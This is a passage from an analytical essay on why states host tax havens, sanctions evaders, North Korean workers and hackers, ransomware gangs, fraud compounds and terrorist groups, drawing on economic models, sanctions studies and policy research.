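This scale has a world average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13. Dharmapala and Hines then ran a probit regression on 208 countries and territories to estimate how various traits change the probability of being a haven. They controlled for income, population, region, UN membership, access to the sea and distance from the main centres of capital. Better-governed places were still more likely to be havens.

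For places with fewer than a million people, the estimated likelihood of being a haven was 26% with governance at Brazil's level and about 61% at Portugal's. This estimate is based on only 56 places and is borderline statistically significant. The result for all countries is better supported, and it held under many changes to the method, including a different list of havens.

The link between good governance and haven status is still an association. In a working paper with the same title, Dharmapala and Hines (2006) had gone further, using the origin of each country's legal system to argue that good governance leads countries to become havens. The 2009 article is more cautious, noting that today's havens have all been havens since at least the early 1980s, so researchers can't observe well-governed countries becoming havens. It does show that bureaucratic efficiency in 1980–83 predicts haven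 status in 2004, but because these countries were already havens by then, this doesn't establish which came first.

Dharmapala and Hines explain the pattern by arguing that a low tax rate does little to attract companies unless they trust the government not to seize their money, raise the tax or ruin the economy later. Figures on American companies' foreign assets in 55 countries support this. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6% more American investment. In the other half, lower taxes made no detectable difference. A badly governed country that cut its taxes might therefore attract few companies, which would explain why so few such countries have tried.

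Slemrod's findings on postage stamps complicate this explanation. Better-governed countries were also more likely to sell stamps to foreign collectors, who don't have to rely on a government's promises once they have their stamps. Measures of good governance may partly reflect whether a government is competent enough to run a profitable sideline.

Governance also seems to matter less when the customers are criminals. Slemrod found no link between a country's governance and its likelihood of being a money-laundering centre after controlling for other traits. The 2006 paper gives an average governance score of 0.51 for countries that the OECD accused of facilitating money laundering. That is lower than the havens' score but well above the world average, so good governance doesn't rule a country out as a host for criminals.

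### Why the last haven costs most to close

In *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) model the campaign against havens as a game between two havens and a high-tax country, which could stand for the whole OECD.

1. The high-tax country offers the havens money to close. It can approach them one after the other, or make a joint offer that pays out only if both accept.
2. It sets its own tax rate, up to a political maximum.
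3. Each haven still open sets a fee for hiding savings.
4. Savers put their money where it costs them least.

Some savings never leave their home country. Others go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, and only if its fee is no higher than the tax. The rest go to whichever haven charges the lowest fee.

While both havens are open, they undercut each other to attract these price-shoppers. Either haven could instead give up on the price-shoppers and charge only its loyal savers the top tax rate, r, which would earn it hr, where h is one haven's loyal savings. If the havens are equal in size, competition pushes their average earnings down to hr. When one haven closes, the other has no competitor to undercut it, so it can charge the price-shoppers the top rate too and earn (h + m)r, where m is the price-shoppers' savings. In the decision rule, each haven's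 M therefore depends on how many other havens are open.

The model has only two havens, but the same reasoning works for three equal ones. Suppose residents of the high-tax country have savings of 1,000. Of this, 700 will never leave, each haven has 50 that will go to no other haven, and 150 goes wherever the fee is lowest. The top tax rate is 2%. A unit of public revenue is worth 1.3 units to the country, because raising it from other taxes would damage the economy.

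While two or three havens are open, each earns 50 × 2% = 1. The last one open earns (50 + 150) × 2% = 4. If the country buys them out separately, it must pay 1 to the first, 1 to the second and 4 to the third, a total of 6. With a joint offer, each haven knows that if it refuses, all three will stay open and it will go on earning 1. Each should therefore accept 1, and the total is 3.

Whether the campaign is worth running depends on this difference. Closing all three havens brings in 6 more in tax, which is worth 7.8 to the country. Savers lose 3, because they now pay 6 in tax on money that used to cost them 3 in fees. The country therefore gains 4.8 before it pays the havens. Each unit it pays them also costs 1.3, so it comes out ahead only if it pays less than about 3.7.

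| What the high-tax country does | Total paid to havens | Its gain or loss compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buys out one haven | 1 | 0 |
| Buys out two | 2 | −3 |
| Buys out all three separately | 6 | −3 |
| Buys out all three with a joint offer | 3 | +0.9 |

Closing two of three havens is worse than closing none, because the third can then charge everyone the full rate. Paying the third to close doesn't recover the loss, since it will demand as much as it now earns. An official running such a campaign could easily misjudge it, because the first havens are cheap to close and the trouble comes with the last.

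Separate buyouts might cost even more than 6. The calculation assumes that the first two havens expect the campaign to stop if they refuse. If they expected it to continue anyway, each would want to be the last one open and could hold out for as much as 4.

The joint offer has a weakness too, because a single refusal blocks it. If each haven expects another to refuse, it loses nothing by refusing as well. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a small payment to any haven that accepts when another doesn't. That would solve the problem among havens that care only about money, but it wouldn't persuade one with another reason to stay open. The high-tax country must also convince the havens that it will pay almost nothing if one of them refuses.

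If a campaign must target havens one at a time, Elsayyad and Konrad recommend starting with the haven that has the most loyal customers. Slemrod and Wilson, in *Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens*, are more hopeful about partial campaigns. In their model, abolishing a few of the larger havens leaves every country better off, including the remaining havens. Elsayyad and Konrad reply that this model doesn't specifically include competition between havens, which keeps fees low in their own model.

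Real campaigns have relied on threats more than payments. Elsayyad and Konrad use payments mainly to keep the model simple. The arithmetic is similar for threats. In the example, an expected penalty of just over 1 would close either of the first two havens, while closing the last would take a penalty of more than 4.

### The campaigns of 1998 and 2009

The OECD began its campaign in 1998 with a report on what it called harmful tax competition. The OECD objected to very low special tax rates, to secrecy, and to tax breaks that countries gave foreigners but denied their own residents. It found 47 such arrangements among its own members. It also drew up a list of uncooperative havens. By 2004, 33 countries and territories outside the OECD had promised to be more open and to exchange information, but Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco had not.

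Many of those promises were conditional on OECD members doing the same, and few led to much at first. Between 2000 and April 2009, OECD countries and the havens signed only 100 agreements to exchange tax information. Elsayyad and Konrad cite a study of foreign investment in the Cayman Islands and other havens that found that the OECD's campaign had no significant effect.

The financial crisis gave governments a stronger reason to look for lost revenue. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened economic sanctions against havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The OECD named 42 havens that fell short, and all of them agreed to the demand within five days. The world's havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. This is good evidence that a credible threat can change what hosts agree to, and it goes against Slemrod's weak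 result for sanctions.

The havens gave up less than it seemed. Linking all 52 havens to the about 220 countries and territories that might want information from them would have taken around 11,000 information-exchange treaties. A haven could leave the blacklist by signing 12, and nearly a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens.

One of the richest people in France had two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million when France and Switzerland amended their tax treaty in August 2009. Her wealth manager was secretly recorded proposing to move the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

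Johannesen and Zucman wanted to know how typical this was. The Bank for International Settlements gave them access to data on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home country. Using data from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, they compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty and pairs that had not.

A treaty reduced the deposits that residents of the partner country held in the haven by about 11%. Some of these deposits belonged to companies that the treaty didn't affect. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by around 22%. Most evaders therefore seem to have left their money where it was.

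Depositors who moved their money mostly chose another haven. Each additional treaty a country signed with other havens raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty. Havens that had a treaty with the country gained nothing. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Deposits in Cyprus may have grown for other reasons, so the 1.2% estimate, which comes from comparing country pairs, is more convincing than these two cases.

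Johannesen and Zucman conclude that their findings support a simultaneous agreement of the kind Elsayyad and Konrad propose. The findings do confirm an important part of Elsayyad and Konrad's model, since customers moved to the hosts that had conceded least. But they don't show whether those hosts raised their fees, which is why the last haven becomes so expensive in the model. The model also assumes that savers loyal to one haven will bring their money home when it closes. That may be too optimistic, since Johannesen and Zucman found no significant return of money.

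The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the model, because a haven that signed one of these treaties hadn't really stopped being a haven. It had to answer only requests about particular taxpayers, and only if the requesting government already had a well-documented suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 tax treaties from 2006 to 2010. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

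### Automatic exchange and the minimum tax

Under automatic exchange, tax authorities receive account data without first having to suspect anyone. A standard that the OECD published in 2014 has banks report foreigners' accounts to their own government every year, and that government passes the data to the account holders' home countries. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. Because so many joined within a few years, the process was much closer to a simultaneous agreement than the treaties of 2009 had been, although no haven made its promise conditional on all the others joining.

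The United States has not joined. It collects data on Americans' foreign accounts under its own law and gives other governments less in return. If the model is right, the remaining demand for secrecy should move towards the large financial centres that stay outside, increasing their reward for doing so. No other government is well placed to threaten the United States with sanctions, so if it became the last haven, it could also be the hardest one to punish.

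The global minimum tax, which the OECD calls Pillar Two, applies to companies rather than individual savers. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for companies with annual revenues over €750 million. If a company pays less than that in one country, other countries where it operates can collect the difference. A haven that keeps its rate at zero no longer saves such a company any money, so the haven might as well collect the 15% itself.

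In theory, this approach avoids the problem of the last haven. Nobody has to buy out or threaten each host, because the rule removes the tax savings the host was selling. A haven that refuses to join doesn't gain the customers of those that did, because other governments will tax those customers anyway.

Early signs suggest that havens profit when they cooperate. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Ireland, which is on Dharmapala and Hines's list of havens, expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, as The Irish Times reported in 2026 under the headline *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*. These are forecasts, but the tax is already in operation. *Analysis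 of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a review of companies' filings in 34 jurisdictions.

Havens may still find other ways to compete. Speck asks whether they will use their new revenue to attract companies with tax incentives, which could return some of the tax to those companies. The rules also now contain a carve-out for the United States, and Baker (2026), in *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires*, asks whether the minimum tax has survived it. If no other country will collect the difference, a company again has a reason to look for a low rate. The minimum tax therefore depends on the companies' home governments staying in the agreement, and the United States, the most important of them, has partly left.

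### Guests that the host has no reason to fear

Tax havens are unusually exposed to pressure because they need respectable customers. A company might leave a blacklisted haven to protect its own reputation. Smugglers and armed groups have no such reputation to protect, so a terrorism list has to threaten the host's other interests. Havens also have to advertise, so they are easy to identify. Bermuda's low taxes were public knowledge, whereas American and British intelligence agencies spent years tracking Khan's shipments to Libya.

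Dangerous actors may also want different things from a host than companies do. The companies Dharmapala and Hines studied wanted courts and stable laws, but a fugitive may mainly want the police to stay away, which a badly governed state can offer. Slemrod's result for money laundering suggests that criminals care less about governance than companies do. Looking for hosts only among places like Jersey and Luxembourg would therefore be a mistake.

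The largest difference is K, which is close to zero for a tax haven. So when other havens close, the last one gets more business and higher fees at no extra risk. In the three-haven example, it ends up with 200 in savings, up from an average of about 100.

A state that became the last refuge for armed groups could also charge more, but it would take in groups that had previously been spread across several countries. K would rise along with M, and foreign governments would watch the state more closely. If the danger grew faster than the payments, the last host would be the easiest to persuade. It is just as uncertain whether the last states outside an AI agreement would be easy to persuade, because that depends on how much they would fear what they were hosting.

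## The view that a powerful protector decides: sanctions evasion and ransomware

The United States has stayed out of the automatic exchange of bank data, and no other government has penalized it for doing so. A small haven that tried the same would probably need a powerful protector. On the protector view, such protection decides most cases of hosting, and a great power can also protect itself. If the view is right, many of the most useful hosts will be great powers or regime members in good standing, and whether suppliers cut a government off will matter less than who protects it.

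In the decision rule, a protector lowers C, the penalty for being exposed. The member state in the earlier example refused the smuggler's deal when C was 40. Before counting the penalty, the deal was worth 10 + 2 − 3 = 9. With a 50% chance of exposure, the member would accept if C fell below 18, so a protector would have to block just over half of the penalty. If the protector blocked three quarters, C would be 10 and the member would be in the same position as the outsider. Exclusion and protection can therefore produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell which one caused it.

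### Who trades with a sanctioned state

Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) examines third countries that undermined American sanctions, using 96 episodes between 1950 and 2002. The sanctions failed in almost two thirds of the episodes. Some third countries traded with the target for profit. A smaller number gave it aid for political reasons, at their own expense.

Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is Early's main example of the profitable kind. It has supplied Iran with goods since the United States first imposed sanctions in 1979. In 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from the messaging network that most banks use for international payments. Iran then sold gas to Turkey for lira and spent the lira on gold. When this attracted publicity, couriers began flying gold from Turkey to Dubai. Many carried it in their hand luggage, within the legal limit of 50 kilograms a visit. Turkey's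 gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Turkey belongs to NATO. The UAE has been a military ally of the United States since 1994, and Dubai's sanctions-busting sped up after that alliance began.

Soviet support for Cuba is the best-known political case. Early argues that a government will pay to defeat sanctions only if it has a strong political motive, has money to spare and can't defeat them through profitable trade. The Soviet Union, China during the Cold War and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez all fit these conditions. China after the Cold War fits less well, because it both traded with Cuba and gave it aid.

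In Early's statistical analysis, even one major profit-driven partner greatly reduced the chance that sanctions would work. Sanctions also did worse when foreign aid to the target was growing, and better when it suddenly fell. Early then tested which countries became profit-driven sanctions busters. They tended to have large, open economies, to be near the target and to have traded with it before. US allies were also far more likely than other countries to become sanctions busters. Early argues that an alliance provides political cover, because Washington would risk angering a friendly government by trying to stop the trade.

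This is good evidence that membership and friendship don't prevent hosting, but weaker evidence that a protector decides whether a state hosts, because the factors that made trade profitable mattered most in Early's results. Traders in Dubai wanted the business anyway, and the alliance helps explain why they could keep it. Much of the trade was also legal and in ordinary goods. A government that tolerates it takes a smaller risk than one that shelters hackers or buys from an arms smuggler.

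### North Korea's arms customers

North Korea is a harder case, because every UN member is supposed to enforce the sanctions against it. The Security Council banned its exports of major weapons in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and extended the ban to all arms in 2009. *Target Markets*, a study by Andrea Berger of RUSI, divided the buyers who continued into three groups, according to NK News' *Syria, Iran among N. Korea's “resilient” customers*.

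| Customers | Examples | Why they bought | What might make them stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | Syria, Iran, Burma, Uganda, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Old political and military ties, reliable supply, shared isolation and, to some extent, price | Little short of a wider political change |
| Reluctant | Ethiopia, and Yemen before its civil war | Dependence on North Korea to supply or service old weapons, or too little money for other suppliers | Seizures, pressure, or help in finding another supplier |
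| Ad hoc | The Republic of the Congo, possibly Tanzania | Cheap repairs to Cold War weapons, with little awareness of the sanctions | Much the same as for reluctant customers |

Most of the known customers were resilient. Berger doubts the popular explanation that pariah states simply stick together, since isolation and low prices rarely explain a customer's whole decision. Several African buyers received large amounts of Western aid, which they could have lost.

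Ethiopia's case suggests why some of them didn't lose it. In January 2007, three months after the first UN ban, the American government let Ethiopia receive North Korean military equipment. Ethiopian troops were then fighting Islamists in Somalia with American support. As with Pakistan in 1980, Washington tolerated the host's conduct because it needed the host for something else.

Customers have also left. Berger found that the Republic of the Congo was open to pressure, as the theory predicted for an ad hoc buyer. During a visit by South Korea's president in 2016, Uganda, one of the resilient customers, announced that it would end military and police cooperation with North Korea, though it is uncertain how fully it did so.

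Berger expected North Korea to become less relevant as an arms dealer, because the embargo denied it modern designs and its customers would eventually retire the old weapons it knew how to repair. RUSI's *Profiting from Proliferation?* similarly finds that the market for North Korea's missile and nuclear technology has shrunk, although the country still needs hard currency and may have older equipment to sell off. In 2023, however, North Korea found a very large customer in Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine with Soviet-calibre artillery and needed enormous quantities of the ammunition North Korea had.

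### Workers and stolen cryptocurrency

In 2017 the UN Security Council told every member state to send home the North Koreans earning money on its territory by the end of 2019. *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives the best current estimate of how many remain, between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries. The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan. The workers earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the state takes 80–90% of their wages.

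China has 20,000 to 70,000 of these workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves about 600 to 1,300 for all other hosts combined. So around 98% of the workers are in two countries that hold vetoes on the Security Council and voted for the ban. An earlier UN count, from March 2024, found more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that the number of smaller hosts has been falling while China and Russia continue to host workers.

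Russia is an active host, while China looks more like a passive one that tightens and loosens its controls. Russia has created a student visa scheme to disguise workers, some of whom build military drones in factories at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, then let in about 10,000 new ones by January 2026.

Hosts with less protection have sometimes given in to pressure. RAND's *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* recommends dismantling a construction network called Malaysia Korea Partners and ending visa-free entry for North Koreans. Malaysia had been more welcoming to North Koreans than most countries, but in 2021 it extradited a North Korean businessman to the United States on money-laundering charges, and North Korea broke off relations. Malaysia lost little, so the case doesn't show that it would have given up someone more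 valuable to it.

Theft now earns North Korea far more than labour. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) attributes at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency to North Korean hackers in 2024. The US State Department put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). For 2026, *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, estimates $7.4 billion. Most of this came from the theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October, which American authorities blame on North Korea and North Korea denies.

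The hackers still need someone to turn the tokens into money they can spend. MSMT found that the hackers relied heavily on private brokers in China, and that at least 15 Chinese banks had handled funds from thefts or from North Korean IT workers. Some of the governments on the team gave China most of this information in 2024, including names. China can't easily claim it didn't know about those people, though it could still say the evidence was too weak to act on.

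A launderer may also not need a state for part of the job. BNN Bloomberg's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) traces some of the money to THORChain, an exchange that describes itself as decentralized and runs on a network of computers. The FBI asked the network to block the thieves' addresses, yet researchers estimate that more than $600 million has passed through it, though that figure may count some funds twice. By contrast, the companies that issue some of the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the haul. If this pattern holds, a protector matters most at the end of the laundering process, when someone has to pay out cash.

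### The end of the UN panel

From 2010 to 2024 a UN panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea and published 20 reports. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By then the panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. In its last month, three of its experts travelled to Ukraine, examined the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv, and identified it as North Korean. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) concludes that Russia used its veto to prevent scrutiny of its own conduct. The eleven governments that run the team are not neutral, but the timing makes this explanation convincing.

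The veto may have done little to reduce the chance of exposure (p), because the eleven governments set up their team six months later and it has since published detailed accounts of the arms trade, the thefts and the workers. Russia's veto over new sanctions probably protects both countries more, because the governments can impose their own sanctions but can't make new penalties binding on everyone. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that the United States, Australia and the EU have recently added sanctions of their own. North Korea replied that pressure wouldn't change its position.

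Losing the panel may have mattered anyway. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a Seoul human rights group's claim that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports have recovered without UN oversight, through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. This doesn't establish that the end of the panel caused the recovery, since Russia and North Korea were growing closer over the same period.

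### What Russia gave for shells and soldiers

North Korea began sending Russia ammunition in September 2023. One government in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that it sent up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 2024, in 49 shipments. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used public information to estimate a total of 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. MSMT also reports that North Korea sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 11,000 soldiers late that year, with perhaps 3,000 more in early 2025. Russia and North Korea confirmed the troop deployment in April 2025.

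In return, Russia is believed to have supplied short-range air defence systems, including at least one Pantsir vehicle, and electronic jamming equipment. It has also told North Korea how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which has helped to improve their guidance. North Korea could hardly have obtained that information elsewhere, because no other customer was firing its missiles in a major war.

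Russia has also provided North Korea with oil and banking. Countries may together supply North Korea with no more than 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year, and the deliveries that governments reported to the UN for 2024 came to about 60% of that. The Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian terminal between March and October, and estimated that the tankers collected more than a million barrels. A bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia that Russia controls, has held rouble accounts that North Korea can use to make payments.

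The exchange resembles the one that probably brought North Korea centrifuge technology from Pakistan, because each side had something the other found hard to buy. Here, though, Russia is both customer and protector. V is high because Russia needs the ammunition, and C is low partly because Russia can block Security Council action.

### Ransomware gangs in Russia

Russia gives criminal hackers a looser kind of protection. Investigators have inferred its unwritten terms from the gangs' behaviour and from criminal cases abroad. The gangs avoid targets in Russia and most other former Soviet states, and they help the security services when asked. In return, the Russian police generally leave them alone. The constitution also forbids the extradition of Russian citizens.

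The gangs' software offers some evidence for these terms. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian. DarkSide, the gang whose attack led to the closure of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast in May 2021, used such a check. There is also evidence of favours. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the gang Evil Corp in 2019, it said the gang's leader had worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. British investigators said in 2024 that his father-in-law, a former FSB officer, had used his influence to protect the gang after those sanctions.

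Under these terms Russia faces little risk from the actors it hosts, so K is low, and the favours add to V. Police and officials may also take bribes. None of this requires the government to direct the attacks. MSMT describes the Russian gangs that work with North Korean hackers as criminal organizations rather than arms of the state.

Russia has shown that it can act against the gangs. President Biden pressed President Putin about them in the summer of 2021, and on 14 January 2022 the FSB announced raids on 14 members of REvil, one of the most damaging gangs. The FSB said it had acted on information from the United States. An American official said one of those arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack. The FSB evidently knew where to find them, which is strong evidence that Russia had been a passive host rather than an unwilling one.

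Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with Washington on cybercrime collapsed. Russian prosecutors pursued the REvil suspects for payment-card crimes rather than for the attacks on foreign companies. In 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. In 2025 it convicted four more and released them for time already served. The Russian government may have made the arrests as a gesture during negotiations with Washington over Ukraine, but nobody outside the government can be sure.

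The business has also attracted North Korea. MSMT reports that one group of North Korean hackers has leased ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang, since at least February 2025, and used it against an American healthcare provider. Another group used ransomware from Play, a gang that has hit more than 900 victims since 2022 and may be based in Russia. Russians also run many of the services that hide the origin of stolen cryptocurrency, often on rented servers in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch investigators have shut down some of these services, but the people who run them are much harder to reach if they stay in Russia.

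### Fraud compounds in Cambodia

Cambodia, a small state, has a large criminal industry. Gangs there run compounds in which workers, many of them captives, use fake romances and investments to defraud people abroad. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that the gangs were holding at least 100,000 people in Cambodia for this purpose. The compounds need land, electricity and guards, so officials can hardly fail to notice them.

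The United States first targeted the money. In May 2025 the Treasury named Huione Group, a financial company in Phnom Penh, as a major money-laundering concern. It said at least $4 billion in illicit funds had passed through the group since 2021, including $37 million from North Korean thefts. In October it cut Huione off from the American financial system. The same day, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour fraud compounds, and moved to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen's network. Prince Group denied wrongdoing.

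Chen had been an adviser to Cambodia's prime minister. In January 2026 the Cambodian government arrested him and sent him to China, its most important foreign backer, rather than to the United States.

This fits the protector view quite well. American penalties had been in force for almost three months, but Cambodia handed Chen to China, the country whose support it most needed. China had a growing reason to want people like him, because many of the victims and captives were Chinese. The American pressure probably mattered too, since it made Chen less useful to Cambodia and froze much of the wealth that had bought his influence. Cambodia, China or both may also have wanted to keep what he knew out of an American courtroom, in which case the handover partly continued the protection.

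### Protectors that restrain their hosts

A protector with enough influence to shield a host can also tell it to stop. Washington has used its influence over allies to end several nuclear weapons programmes, and it eventually did something similar with Dubai. Early finds that changes in American policy between 2006 and 2013 finally began to curb Dubai's trade with Iran, after more than a quarter of a century. These changes included wider use of secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for dealing with a sanctioned state. Washington had become less tolerant of the trade, while the UAE's neighbours and traders had stayed the same.

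China has restrained hosts on its border as well. In 2023, after China began pressing hard for action on fraud, authorities and armed groups in northern Myanmar handed over tens of thousands of suspects to Chinese police. Russia once supported restraint too. Between 2006 and 2017, the Security Council passed ten resolutions imposing sanctions on North Korea, any of which Russia could have vetoed.

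So protection doesn't always lead to more hosting. A host's behavior depends on what its protector wants at the time, which can change quickly in either direction. This amendment is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because its supporters can say that the protector approved if the host keeps its guest and that the protector lost patience if the host gives the guest up. The view explains something only if researchers can establish the protector's interest from other evidence before they look at what the host did.

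A second difficulty is that in the best-documented cases, Russia and China are themselves the hosts, rather than protectors of a smaller host. Those cases show that great powers can ignore rules they voted for, but we can learn less from them about how much risk a great power would take to protect another state's guests. Ethiopia, Dubai and Cambodia are better evidence on that point, and in two of the three the protector eventually wanted the business to stop.

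### Separating protection from exclusion

Russia's trade with North Korea is a poor test of this view, because Russia became an outsider in many markets shortly before it began buying North Korean shells in 2023. Western governments had cut it off from much of their trade, finance and technology after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though it kept its veto on the UN Security Council. An advocate of the exclusion view could say that Russia turned to a banned supplier because it had fewer lawful ones and little goodwill left to lose.

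Ransomware supports the protector view more firmly. Russia was sheltering hackers well before 2022, while it still traded extensively with Europe and belonged to most of the institutions that mattered to it. China is also evidence against exclusion as the explanation. It hosts more North Korean workers than any other country, yet has enormous lawful trade to lose. Governments that might punish China also have much to lose, which protects it much as a veto does.

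The smaller hosts of North Korean workers could provide a cleaner comparison. When the UN panel closed in April 2024, their access to trade and technology did not change, but the risk of UN action fell. If protection matters, countries with close ties to Russia or China should have taken in more workers after that date than similar countries without such ties. If exclusion matters more, numbers should have risen mainly in countries under heavy sanctions, regardless of those ties. Researchers would need yearly figures for each country from before 2024 onward. The monitoring team notified 35 countries before it published its 2026 findings, so some of those governments may already be counting these workers.

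## The view that hosts are often weak or divided: safe havens for terrorists

When the Russian government decided to arrest the REvil hackers, its security service knew where to find them. Many governments that host dangerous actors are less able to act against them. A general may be protecting someone the president wants to expel, or that person may live in an area that neither of them controls.

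The decision rule assumes a single decision-maker who collects the benefits, suffers the penalties and can carry out the decision. On the view that hosts are often weak or divided, many hosts have no such decision-maker. One faction may take the guest's money while another faces the sanctions, and a government that decides to evict its guest may fail to do so.

### Six kinds of support, and the importance of doing nothing

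*Deadly Connections* (2009), a Middle East Quarterly review of Byman's book of the same name, sets out his six kinds of state involvement with terrorist groups.

| Kind | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Strong supporter | Commits itself to the group and gives it significant resources |
| Weak supporter | Helps the group but has few resources to offer |
| Lukewarm supporter | Favours the group or its cause but does little to advance it |
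| Antagonistic supporter | Gives support in order to control the group or weaken its cause |
| Passive supporter | Ignores what the group does, usually because many citizens favour it |
| Unwilling host | Lacks the strength to stop the group |

The decision rule fits strong supporters best, because a passive supporter may gain nothing from the group it hosts and tolerate it only to avoid a quarrel with its own citizens.

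Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, argues that a government's inaction against terrorists can matter as much as deliberate help. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany, received donations from Saudis and planned operations in Malaysia. None of the three governments was sponsoring the group, but Byman considers their inaction at least as important to the attacks as al-Qaeda's haven in Afghanistan.

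That is probably too strong. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in bin Laden-supported camps in Afghanistan between 1996 and the September 11 attacks, and Germany offered nothing comparable. German officials may also have known too little to count as passive supporters in Byman's sense. But Afghanistan couldn't have supplied Saudi donors or recruits used to living in the West, so al-Qaeda did need more than one kind of host.

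The United States was a passive host to the Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. According to Byman, the IRA's American network supplied several hundred weapons a year when the group had perhaps 500 full-time fighters. The FBI ignored the IRA's activities for part of the 1970s. Irish-American voters had powerful allies in Congress, some of the fundraising was legal, and a judge refused to extradite an IRA member who had killed a British soldier, because he considered the killing a political offence. No president could have stopped all of this with an order. Under British pressure, the US government broke up several gun-running rings and, in 1986, changed its extradition treaty with Britain. The IRA's large-scale arms buying in America had collapsed by the mid-1980s, and it turned to Libya.

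A host can be divided without being weak, and it can also be weak by choice. Before 2001 Saudi Arabia had no system for overseeing charities, and because it didn't tax its citizens' incomes, it often lacked the basic financial records needed to trace donations. Its leaders had known about many of these problems for years but had done little about them.

### Sorting havens by will and capability

Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, define a haven as a place where a group can train, recruit and raise money with little fear of attack. They classify havens by whether the government wants to remove the group and whether it can. A government that is both willing and able has no haven, which leaves three types, where the government is willing but unable, able but unwilling, or neither willing nor able. Pakistan had all three types when they wrote.

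| Type | Willing to remove the group? | Able to? | Example in Pakistan | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-sponsored | No | Yes | The Afghan Taliban and their allies, the Haqqani network | Sanctions on the people responsible; strikes on the group if other options fail; regime change as a last resort |
| Government-enabled | No | No | Lashkar-e-Taiba, which attacks India | Help for courts and police in return for proof of a change of policy; otherwise sanctions |
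| Contested | Yes | No | The Pakistani Taliban | Help for the government's forces, deals with local leaders, or strikes on the group |

Lashkar-e-Taiba is the surprising case in the enabled category, because the Pakistani army had supported it for decades. Arsenault and Bacon put it there because they doubt that the army could still get rid of it. The group had a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore and ran schools and ambulances across the country. Its members included former officers, and it recruited in the same districts as the army, so an attack on it might have split the army. A state that can expel a group at first may therefore lose the ability if it waits.

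Arsenault and Bacon also treat the army, rather than the elected government, as the main decision-maker on Pakistan's havens. They propose moving American aid from the army to civilian institutions. But even if civilians took control and wanted Lashkar-e-Taiba gone, its haven would only change to a contested one until Pakistan had courts and police able to deal with the group.

Giving more power to a weak central government can also fail, or start new fighting in regions that have their own leaders. The alternative is to work with those leaders, which is also risky. In 2006 Somali warlords, allegedly with American backing, allied against the Islamic Courts Union, a movement that had won support by providing policing and settling disputes. The public hated the warlords, whose opposition made the Courts more popular.

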